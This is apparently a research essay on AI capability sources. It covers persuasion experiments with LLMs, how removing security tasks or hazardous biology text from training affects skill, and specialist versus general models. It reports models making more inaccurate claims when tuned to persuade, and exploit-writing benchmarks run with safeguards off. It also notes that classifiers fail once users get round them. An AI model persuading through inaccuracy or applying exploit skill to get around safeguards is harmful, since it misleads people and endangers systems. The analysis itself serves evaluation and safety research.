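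Knowing about the listener matters less than many people feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents were given personal data about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This result compares GPT-4 with humans, so it does not show that personalisation works, although news reports often treated it as proof. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal data was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.07).

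Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages tailored to the reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found none either, though they also found no clear benefit from conversation, which the much larger *Science* experiments did detect. The gain from personalisation in those experiments was less than half a point, so a model apparently doesn't need to learn much about a person to persuade them.

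### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 factual claims from the Science conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each one for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

The most persuasive versions were less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer model also had the information prompt, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selecting persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared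 with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all conditions.

Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also added no persuasive benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model under pressure to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence.

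The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. Greater general ability improved both, while the losses in accuracy came with particular prompts and kinds of post-training.

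Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In a later experiment with 6,923 people, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt lied to. Checking each claim also misses some deception. AIhub quotes David Rand, one of the researchers on the Science paper, warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

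### Models against skilled people

The most telling comparison is between models and people who persuade for a living, but earlier studies rarely made it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the existing comparisons between models and humans and found no overall difference, although results varied a lot with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

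In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a human or AI partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. The gap was wider when the partner argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). Claude's advantage shrank by about one point per question, apparently because people became wary after they noticed it arguing for a wrong answer. DeepSeek v3, tested later against the same human results, significantly outperformed the human partners only when arguing for wrong answers.

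The human partners in that study had a motive to persuade but no special skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, including winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The debaters shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The researchers told the models to use information but did not train them further.

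The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by showing them what the model would have said at each point in their old conversations. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points. It disappeared when the researchers slowed the model down and made its messages as short as a debater's. The model had been writing almost 300 words at a time with no delay. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

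The models' lead over experts came mostly from writing quickly and at length rather than from skill in persuasion. Without that advantage, a general-purpose model still matched coached champion debaters. The rules may have held the debaters back, because they banned pasting in prepared answers and typing while waiting for a reply.

Progress over time is harder to interpret. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le reported that newer models clearly beat campaign advertisements, and attributed the improvement to general capability. On immigration, the models raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. But the instructions had also changed. The earlier prompts told the model to listen, build rapport and show compassion, an approach similar to one that did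 badly in the Science experiments, and the models wrote more than twice as many words in the newer conversations. The ranking of models in the later study also did not simply follow general ability. Grok 4 did well on a broad expert-level test but was the least persuasive model in the comparison.

### Would people listen outside a study?

Participants might change their answers only to please the researchers. If so, the effect should disappear when they have something to lose or after months have passed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the study with expert persuaders, people who had talked to a model gave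 about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to a professional canvasser.

However, signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away pennies costs little. The models and prompts that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight prompts, the information prompt was the best at changing attitudes in earlier work but the worst at getting people to sign petitions. All eight had fairly similar effects on signing, so a real link between changing attitudes and getting signatures could have been hard to detect. Still, a high score for changing opinions is poor evidence that a model can change what people do.

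Some of the change in attitudes lasted, but most of it faded. In a follow-up with participants from the expert experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on new donations.

Attention is the more serious problem. Chen, Kalla and colleagues stress that a campaign must get people to receive a message before they can accept it. In simple terms,

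cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person / share of those people persuaded

A better model persuades a larger share of the people who talk to it but does not lower the cost of getting them to talk to it. In one study, chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but traditional methods were judged much easier to use on a large scale.

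The Science experiments are good evidence of what models can do with a willing listener, but much weaker evidence of how they will affect public opinion. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without being recruited, sometimes about politics, but most of those chatbots are not instructed to persuade users to take a side.

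### Ordinary training may already be persuasion training

Much of a model's persuasive skill needs no dedicated training. The small Llama model shifted attitudes by about 6 points after training only for general conversation, which is two-thirds of the 9 points it reached with a system built to select persuasive replies. The same system added less than one point for commercial models, which were more persuasive to begin with. Prompts could add more, but they rely on an ability the model already has.

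It doesn't follow that commercial models learned to persuade purely by accident. Preference tuning depends on people or other models judging which of two answers is better. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Like preference tuning, the system that selected persuasive replies scored answers by how people would react to them. It predicted changes of opinion, whereas preference tuning usually predicts approval. A clear, detailed and confidently worded answer that seems written with an understanding of the reader may do well on both. Participants in the charity experiment rated the model's arguments as stronger than the canvassers', and found the model more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. One would expect training for well-received answers to produce these qualities.

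Training for approval can also work against persuasion. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can teach a model to agree with them, while persuasion means telling them that they are wrong. And if ratings of persuasiveness rarely match real changes in attitude, training on those ratings could do more to make answers sound convincing than to change minds. The jump in GPT-4o's persuasiveness after OpenAI's changes fits the idea that ordinary post-training teaches persuasion, but nobody can be sure without knowing what OpenAI changed.

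This makes "untargeted" an awkward word for persuasion. A full list of the tasks a developer rewarded might include no persuasion task, even if raters had favoured convincing answers thousands of times. Persuasion would then count as untargeted although the model had practised it extensively. Researchers could measure how much that practice matters by running the same attitude experiment on an open model, such as Olmo 3, before and after preference tuning, keeping the prompt and reply length the same.

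## What happens when developers leave a domain out of training?

Developers can leave a whole field out of training and measure what the model can still do in that field. The result shows whether general training is enough to produce the skill. Developers can learn more this way than by running a persuasion experiment before and after preference tuning, which would show only what one stage of training adds.

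Developers have left fields out of training in two ways. Anthropic says it kept security tasks out of the training of some Claude models, but it has not said that it removed text about security from their pretraining data. Other researchers have removed text from the pretraining data, usually text about biological weapons.

Some of the studies that removed text from training compare models that are nearly identical except for the omitted text. Anthropic's releases can't be compared this way because each new Claude model differs from the last in many ways.

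### An attempt to lower one skill

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security skills, that is, to lower them relative to its other skills. In the announcement, Anthropic did not describe the methods or say how well they worked.

The model's security scores still rose. In CyberGym, a model gets a short description of a known flaw and has to trigger it in real software. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1% of the 1,507 tasks. *Section 3*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives 67% for the older Opus 4.6. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 gained at least partial control in 35.2% of attempts. *Firefox 147*, another page of the same summary, gives 15.2% for Opus 4.6. These comparisons are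 rough because Anthropic's figures for the same model shifted a little from one run to another.

The rise in security scores doesn't show that the intervention failed. Opus 4.7 was also a considerably better programmer than Opus 4.6, so its scores might have risen further without the intervention. Measuring the intervention's effect would require a second version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

Complete exploits were still rare. Opus 4.7 wrote three in 250 Firefox attempts, and Opus 4.8, released in May, wrote 22. On OSS-Fuzz, though, the two models did about equally well, and Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest level of severity on three targets, a level Opus 4.8 never reached. Anthropic did not mention its effort to lower security skills when it announced Opus 4.8. If it had stopped that effort, part of the improvement on Firefox could be suppressed skill returning rather than new general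 ability.

### Two models without security tasks

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, is more informative because Anthropic makes the same claim about both. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic uses the slightly more cautious wording that it "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks. Under either wording, Opus 5 could still have had plenty of practice repairing faulty programs.

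Anthropic ran the tests below with its safeguards against misuse switched off. The last column shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus model covered:

share covered = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
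| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it gained full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The Firefox and ExploitBench tests start from known flaws, while this version of OSS-Fuzz has about 830 entry points and gives no hint about what might be wrong. Anthropic used nine challenges from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which simulates long attacks on networks with monitoring systems and simulated employees.

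(One figure in Anthropic's documents conflicts with the table. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 caused crashes on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. Opus 4.8's own card gives 61.5% as the share on which it failed, so the later figure is probably a slip.)

If Anthropic has described the training accurately, a model with no dedicated security practice wrote almost six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor. It was also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at causing crashes. This supports the view, which The Decoder attributes to AISI, that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

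Leaving security tasks out of training does not by itself determine how skilled a model becomes at security. Anthropic also attributes Claude Sonnet 5's security skill to general ability rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. If neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 was trained on dedicated security tasks, something else must explain the large difference between them.

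### What else changed between the Opus models

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is only an estimate of how much general improvement can raise security skill, because other things may have changed too.

Opus 5 may have improved because it had read more about the tests. Its training data run to May 2026, after Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws and Anthropic published its results on exploiting them, so some of the data may discuss those flaws or similar attacks. Recall is a less convincing explanation for the result on OSS-Fuzz, where the share of targets with a crash doubled, because the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software. Opus 5 also improved, though by less, on CyScenarioBench, which is private and uses newly written scenarios.

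The training data also included text generated by other models, but Anthropic does not say which models or what the text was about. If some of it came from a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have learned useful ways of working on security problems without attempting any security tasks itself. General programming examples might be enough to pass on habits such as testing each assumption before moving on.

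Anthropic's 250 Firefox attempts consist of five from each of 50 crash categories. The model can look through all the crashes and choose which one to develop, so the attempts are not 250 separate problems. *Firefox 147* reports that when Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws from the original test, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%, although it still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts. The Opus 5 card does not give Opus 5's Firefox score without those two flaws. Some of the jump from 22 exploits to 131 may therefore reflect greater reliability on a couple of unusually useful flaws, rather than an ability to exploit many different ones.

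General ability may still have a large effect. Opus 5 also more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult technical tasks. A model that had improved that much would probably write better exploits even if its developers had never thought about security.

### The gap to Mythos 5

It would be tempting to treat the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as the effect of security training. The two comparisons measure different things, however:

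Opus 5 − Opus 4.8 = general improvement + other changes

Mythos 5 − Opus 5 = difference in general ability + effect of model size + effect of any security training + other differences

Anthropic has not said that Mythos 5 trained on security tasks. The Mythos 5 system card describes the training data in the same broad terms as the Opus 5 card, and the introduction to its security results does not address the question. Anthropic said earlier that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, but it may have trained that model's successor differently. Anthropic deliberately avoided security tasks when training Opus 5, which suggests it thought they could make a difference but does not show that it used them for Mythos 5.

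Size could explain some of the gap. Anthropic describes the Mythos models as a class above Opus, and Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Price is only weak evidence of size, since a developer can charge whatever customers will pay. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes part of the gap to the training Anthropic avoided, but also thinks Mythos has qualities people associate with a larger model.

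A difference in general ability explains the gap less well. Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a programming test, and beat it on Frontier-Bench, but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. Either exploit writing draws on something these general tests barely measure, or Mythos 5 had more relevant practice.

The Firefox results show where Opus 5 fell short. An attempt succeeds if the model first gains some control of the program and then turns this into a complete exploit:

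P(exploit) = P(control) × P(exploit, given control)

Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 172 attempts and finished the exploit in 22 of them, or 13%. Opus 5 gained control in 218 attempts and finished 131, or 60%. Mythos 5 gained control in 225 and finished 221, or 98%. Opus 5 gained control nearly as often as Mythos 5, so almost all of its disadvantage was in finishing the exploit.

General skills alone could produce this pattern, because finishing an exploit may take many more steps than gaining partial control, and small differences in reliability would add up over those steps. Dedicated practice would also produce it if the training rewarded complete exploits. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

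AISI found almost no gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. It gave an early version of Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on simulated networks. The model finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though the Mythos models completed more steps on average. AISI judged Opus 5 and the Mythos models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks after getting inside.

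Those networks contain weaknesses such as old software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Attacking them may depend more on exploring patiently and keeping track of information than on inventing a difficult exploit. That would explain why Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 there but not on Firefox. CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it also tests attacks on networks and Mythos 5 did considerably better than Opus 5 on it.

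The gap in Anthropic's own tests remained with the next Mythos release. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its security tests. The new card again described the training data only in general terms.

Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 5, separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests, rather than relying on the omission to keep the model safe. Earlier results show that classifiers can be much more effective than omission. With its classifiers on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the CyberGym flaws, compared with 78.8% without them, and made no progress on Firefox. But classifiers don't remove the skill from the model, so they protect against misuse only as long as users can't get round them or run the model without them.

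### Removing hazardous text

Anyone can change a model whose parameters are free to download, and the developer cannot force users to keep a classifier switched on. This makes removing dangerous material from the training data more attractive for such models. Removing the material is also a stricter test of where a skill comes from than leaving out practice tasks, because the model never reads the relevant text.

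O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that might help someone misuse biology. They first searched documents for a list of suspicious terms. In one version of the filter, a small language model then classified the flagged documents, so that harmless papers that only mentioned a virus would be kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

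The filtered models did far worse on questions about hazardous biology. Many multiple-choice questions can be guessed from their wording or from implausible alternatives, so the researchers also used versions that were harder to guess. On these, the filtered models scored close to chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. This is encouraging, but general tests may not reveal whether the models also lost some harmless knowledge of virology.

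The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text related to biological threats. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Those methods often suppress knowledge that the parameters still contain, so a little more training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

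Even so, the filtered models could use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering had kept the models from learning these facts in training, but they could still read and reason about them. A model connected to a search engine may therefore need protections besides filtering.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar approach in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about this material fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on tests of useful abilities. The fall looks small, but guessing would give 25%, so the relevant comparison is

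(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 67%

The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model did not score far above chance, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well the same filter would work on a leading model. It also shows that removing documents does not always remove all the knowledge they contain, because filters make mistakes and a model can work out some answers from harmless text.

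OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its pair of downloadable models. Outsiders can't tell how much difference this made because they have no unfiltered version for comparison.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

In the translation experiments with PaLM, removing translations from the training data hurt the larger model much less, which gave some reason to expect filtering to become less effective as models grow. A larger model might similarly work out missing science from the text that remains.

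In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of different sizes. They tried both discarding whole documents and removing individual medical tokens while keeping the rest of the text. Removing tokens reduced medical ability by the same amount as discarding documents, with less damage to other abilities.

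Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest ones, reaching a given level in medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power when tokens were removed as it would have without filtering. Loss, a measure of prediction error, falls slowly as computing power increases, so even a moderate difference in ability can correspond to an enormous difference in computing power. Even the largest models were small by commercial standards.

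The two studies' results are compatible. A model can work out much of a translation from separate French and English texts because both languages describe the same world. It has fewer ways to work out which drug doctors prescribe for a rare disease if every passage about the drug is missing. The remaining data may matter as much as the size of the model.

Imperfect labels are a problem for every filter, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) explores an alternative. During training, the researchers directed what a model learned from labelled biology text into a small set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. Some knowledge from unlabelled biology text also ended up there, so the method tolerated missed documents better than ordinary filtering did. The tests used small models trained on Wikipedia, and larger models may not separate knowledge so neatly.

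### A genome model without some viruses

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, learned to predict DNA sequences from about 9 trillion DNA letters drawn from every major branch of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

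Evo 2 predicted many kinds of genetic sequence well, but it was poor at predicting the excluded viral sequences and did little better than chance at judging how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. Training on genomes from bacteria, animals and other viruses did not make up for the omission.

This is good evidence that broad training alone doesn't guarantee skill in every neighbouring field. Evo 2 had learned a great deal about genes and proteins, but evidently not what it needed for these viruses. However, Evo 2 has to infer the rules from DNA sequences, whereas a language model can read a textbook on how viruses work and apply the explanation to an unfamiliar case.

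When developers leave a domain out of training, later training can sometimes restore the missing ability. For an open model, the practical question is how much data, expertise and money this would take.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

Suppose a task depends on one fact that appears only in the removed text. A model that has to choose between n equally plausible possibilities guesses correctly with probability 1/n. If it can do the rest of the task with probability q, then

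P(success) = q / n

Better general ability can raise q to 1, but with n = 100 the model still succeeds only 1% of the time. To do better, it needs the missing fact or a way to infer it.

Writing an exploit depends more on abilities that ordinary programming also teaches, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Leaving out security exercises removes some practice at combining these abilities, but not the abilities themselves, which a developer can hardly withhold from a model it sells to programmers.

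Software also lets a model check its guesses cheaply. If each independent attempt has a 1-in-n chance of being right, the probability that at least one of m attempts works is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87%. A model attacking a program on its own computer may be able to make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon and learn from each failure. A biological experiment can take days and may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. A model that lacked the same amount of knowledge in both fields could therefore replace it much faster in software.

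A task can require both facts and skills. Writing an exploit requires facts about particular defences, and planning an experiment requires general reasoning. A sufficiently capable model might infer a missing biological fact from chemistry or from related organisms. Multiple-choice tests can also make filtering look more successful than it is, because they test the kind of information that a filter removes, while in a real project there might be several ways to work around missing knowledge.

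The comparison is harder still because researchers removed text about biology, while Anthropic left out security tasks. Their results could differ because of what they omitted rather than because of the field. A fairer experiment would start with one model design and remove text, practice tasks, both or neither, first for biology and then for security. Removing security text would take out many bug reports, software patches and explanations of how programs handle memory. The resulting model might write fewer exploits, but it would probably also be worse at repairing ordinary code.

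## Do general models match models built for one field?

A developer can train a model specifically for one field. The label "specialist model" is a good guide to which models have specialist skill only if this training makes a large difference. If it adds little, a model sold for everyday office work may be just as capable.

A developer can build a model for one field by training it from scratch on text from that field or by fine-tuning an existing general model. A third way is to leave the general model unchanged and write a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a procedure to follow. The effect of any of these methods is hard to measure, because the specialist model and the general model it is compared with usually differ in size and age as well.

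### A model built for finance

Bloomberg, which sells financial news and data, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, describe a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on a collection that was about half financial documents and half general text. It beat general models of roughly similar size on financial tasks. GPT-4 came out the same month, and Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

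| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Judging whether financial news is good or bad | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about the price of gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 61 | 57 |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computing power. So financial text helped when models were of similar size, but it could not make up for a difference that big. Neither model was best at every task. On the gold headlines, a version of BERT, a small Google model from 2018, scored 95 after fine-tuning on that one task.

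General models have since become strong in finance, but they are not equally strong in every field. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test from ByteDance, has 1,346 professional tasks, most with 15 to 40 grading criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance but only 42.84% in science and engineering, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best in law and the humanities. Some of this unevenness may come from the difficulty of the tasks, and some from training that the developers haven't described, in which case a "general" model could in effect be specialised in finance.

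### Medical models and the models underneath them

Dedicated training seemed more promising in medicine. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.7% with a simple prompt.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) describes a method that raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters. For each exam question, a program found the five most similar practice questions and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had already written for them. It then asked GPT-4 the exam question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and took the most common answer. The practice questions were medical, so the method used some material from the field, but it also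 improved GPT-4's results on exams in law, accounting and engineering. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview beat the 90.2% without any of this prompting.

This comparison used models from two different companies, and GPT-4 may have been the better model to start with. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing seven medical language models with the exact general models they were built from. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt contained three examples, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. Earlier studies had often tuned the prompt only for the medical model, which made the specialist training look more useful than it was.

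The most likely reason for the poor result is that the general models had already been trained on a lot of medical text, so training them on more added little. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Keng and Sun compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The general model was slightly better at picking the right definition of a medical term (76.1% against 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance) and clearly better at deciding whether a word was jargon in its context (58.8% against 53.1%). In 367 of the 368 jargon questions that only the medical model got wrong, it had classified an ordinary word as jargon. It seems to have learned that words in a patient's notes are usually technical, and to have become too confident about it.

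These were mostly small models that outside groups had fine-tuned, often on a modest budget. A leading developer might do much better by training its own best model further.

### GPT-6 Cyber against Astra

OpenAI has done this in computer security. It gave its general flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, further training for security work and released the result as GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. The two models share a starting point, like the pairs that Jeong and colleagues used. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to improve specialised skills and to refuse less often. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks, according to the same article.

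Park (2026) collected the scores from OpenAI's announcement and system card in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum. The Astra column shows scores for a version that refuses fewer requests and is available to approved customers.

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitGym) | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, with more defences switched on | 29.7% | 36.9% |
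| Exploiting recent flaws in Chrome | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Finding flaws in browser components | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Finding flaws in web applications | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Working out how a program behaves without its source code | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Attacking applications on a remote computer | 0% | 94.7% |
| Irregular's challenges on real systems | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |
| Ordinary software engineering | 83.2% | 83.0% |

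Dedicated training added between about 2 and 8 percentage points on OpenAI's security tests, excluding the remote attacks. It barely reduced performance in ordinary programming. Astra was slightly ahead on the challenges from Irregular, the outside security company, but the difference could easily be chance. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps.

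Astra scored zero on the remote attacks because it refused every task, so the large gap between the two models doesn't show whether Astra could have done them. Refusals may have lowered some of its other scores too. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one of the remote attack tasks, so its score of 94.7% implies there were about 19.

The same thing had happened with the previous generation. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 2.0%, even for approved customers. On tests of skill, the results were mixed. The Cyber model was better at writing exploits on ExploitGym and at judging how serious a new flaw was. It was worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol was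 also better at building full exploits for Chrome within the standard limit of 300 steps, but doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

A customer who pays for GPT-6 Cyber, at twice Astra's price, is therefore buying willingness at least as much as skill.

New general models have also brought larger gains than security training has. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. The general model Astra scored 42.4%, which is 10.3 points higher, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, a further 6.1 points. Irregular found that the average success rate on simulated long attacks rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra.

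The benefit of security training may even be shrinking. One way to measure it is the share of the general model's failures that the specialist version removes:

share removed = (specialist score − general score) / (100 − general score)

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores for June 2026. GPT-5.5-Cyber raised the ExploitGym score from 25.95% to 39.5%, and the score on SEC-bench Pro, the browser test in the table, from 63.1% to 69.8%. It removed about 18% of the failures on each test, compared with about 11% in November. But OpenAI rebuilt ExploitGym between the two dates, and it isn't clear how often the general model refused in June, so two pairs of numbers can't establish a trend.

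OpenAI's most impressive evidence for GPT-6 Cyber comes from real software. Shao reports that researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with Sol. No published run used Astra for the same task, so the security training may have contributed very little to the result.

These results measure what additional training achieved. OpenAI may have trained Astra on security tasks too. If it did, a small gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber shows that Astra had already had most of the useful practice. The label would be a poor guide to skill either way, but Astra's skill would be a by-product only if OpenAI had not trained it on security tasks.

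### Small models and narrow tasks

Small models trained for security can beat large general ones when the task is narrow enough, even though security training adds little to a flagship model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* gives several examples, but the company that chose them sells such a system, and its test of small models on Mythos Preview's flaws drew the objections described earlier. One example is CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models from IBM with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest CyberPal model came first at matching reported flaws to the right category of weakness, and the smallest came second.

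IBM's paper, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), lists the losing models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. All of them were old by the end of 2026. Matching a report to a category is also very different from breaking into a network, because it has a fixed list of answers and plenty of past examples, much like the gold headlines task on which BERT beat GPT-4.

Cost is a better reason than accuracy to build such models. AISLE also cites LoRA Land, a set of 25 small models that each cost under $8 to fine-tune and beat GPT-4 on some of the tasks they were made for. Suppose fine-tuning costs F, and one answer costs g from a general model and s from the small one. The small model pays for itself after

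n = F / (g − s)

answers. If F is $8, g is one cent and s is a tenth of a cent, that takes about 890 answers, which a busy company might need in an hour. BloombergGPT had a training budget of about 1.3 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, and with the same saving per answer, it would need almost 300 million answers to pay for itself, and GPT-4 was already out when Bloomberg announced it.

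### A scaffold for diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a specialist system for medical diagnosis that uses only a general model. Its scaffold has the model work through a case in five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses the next test, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth tracks the cost of tests, and a fifth checks the work for mistakes.

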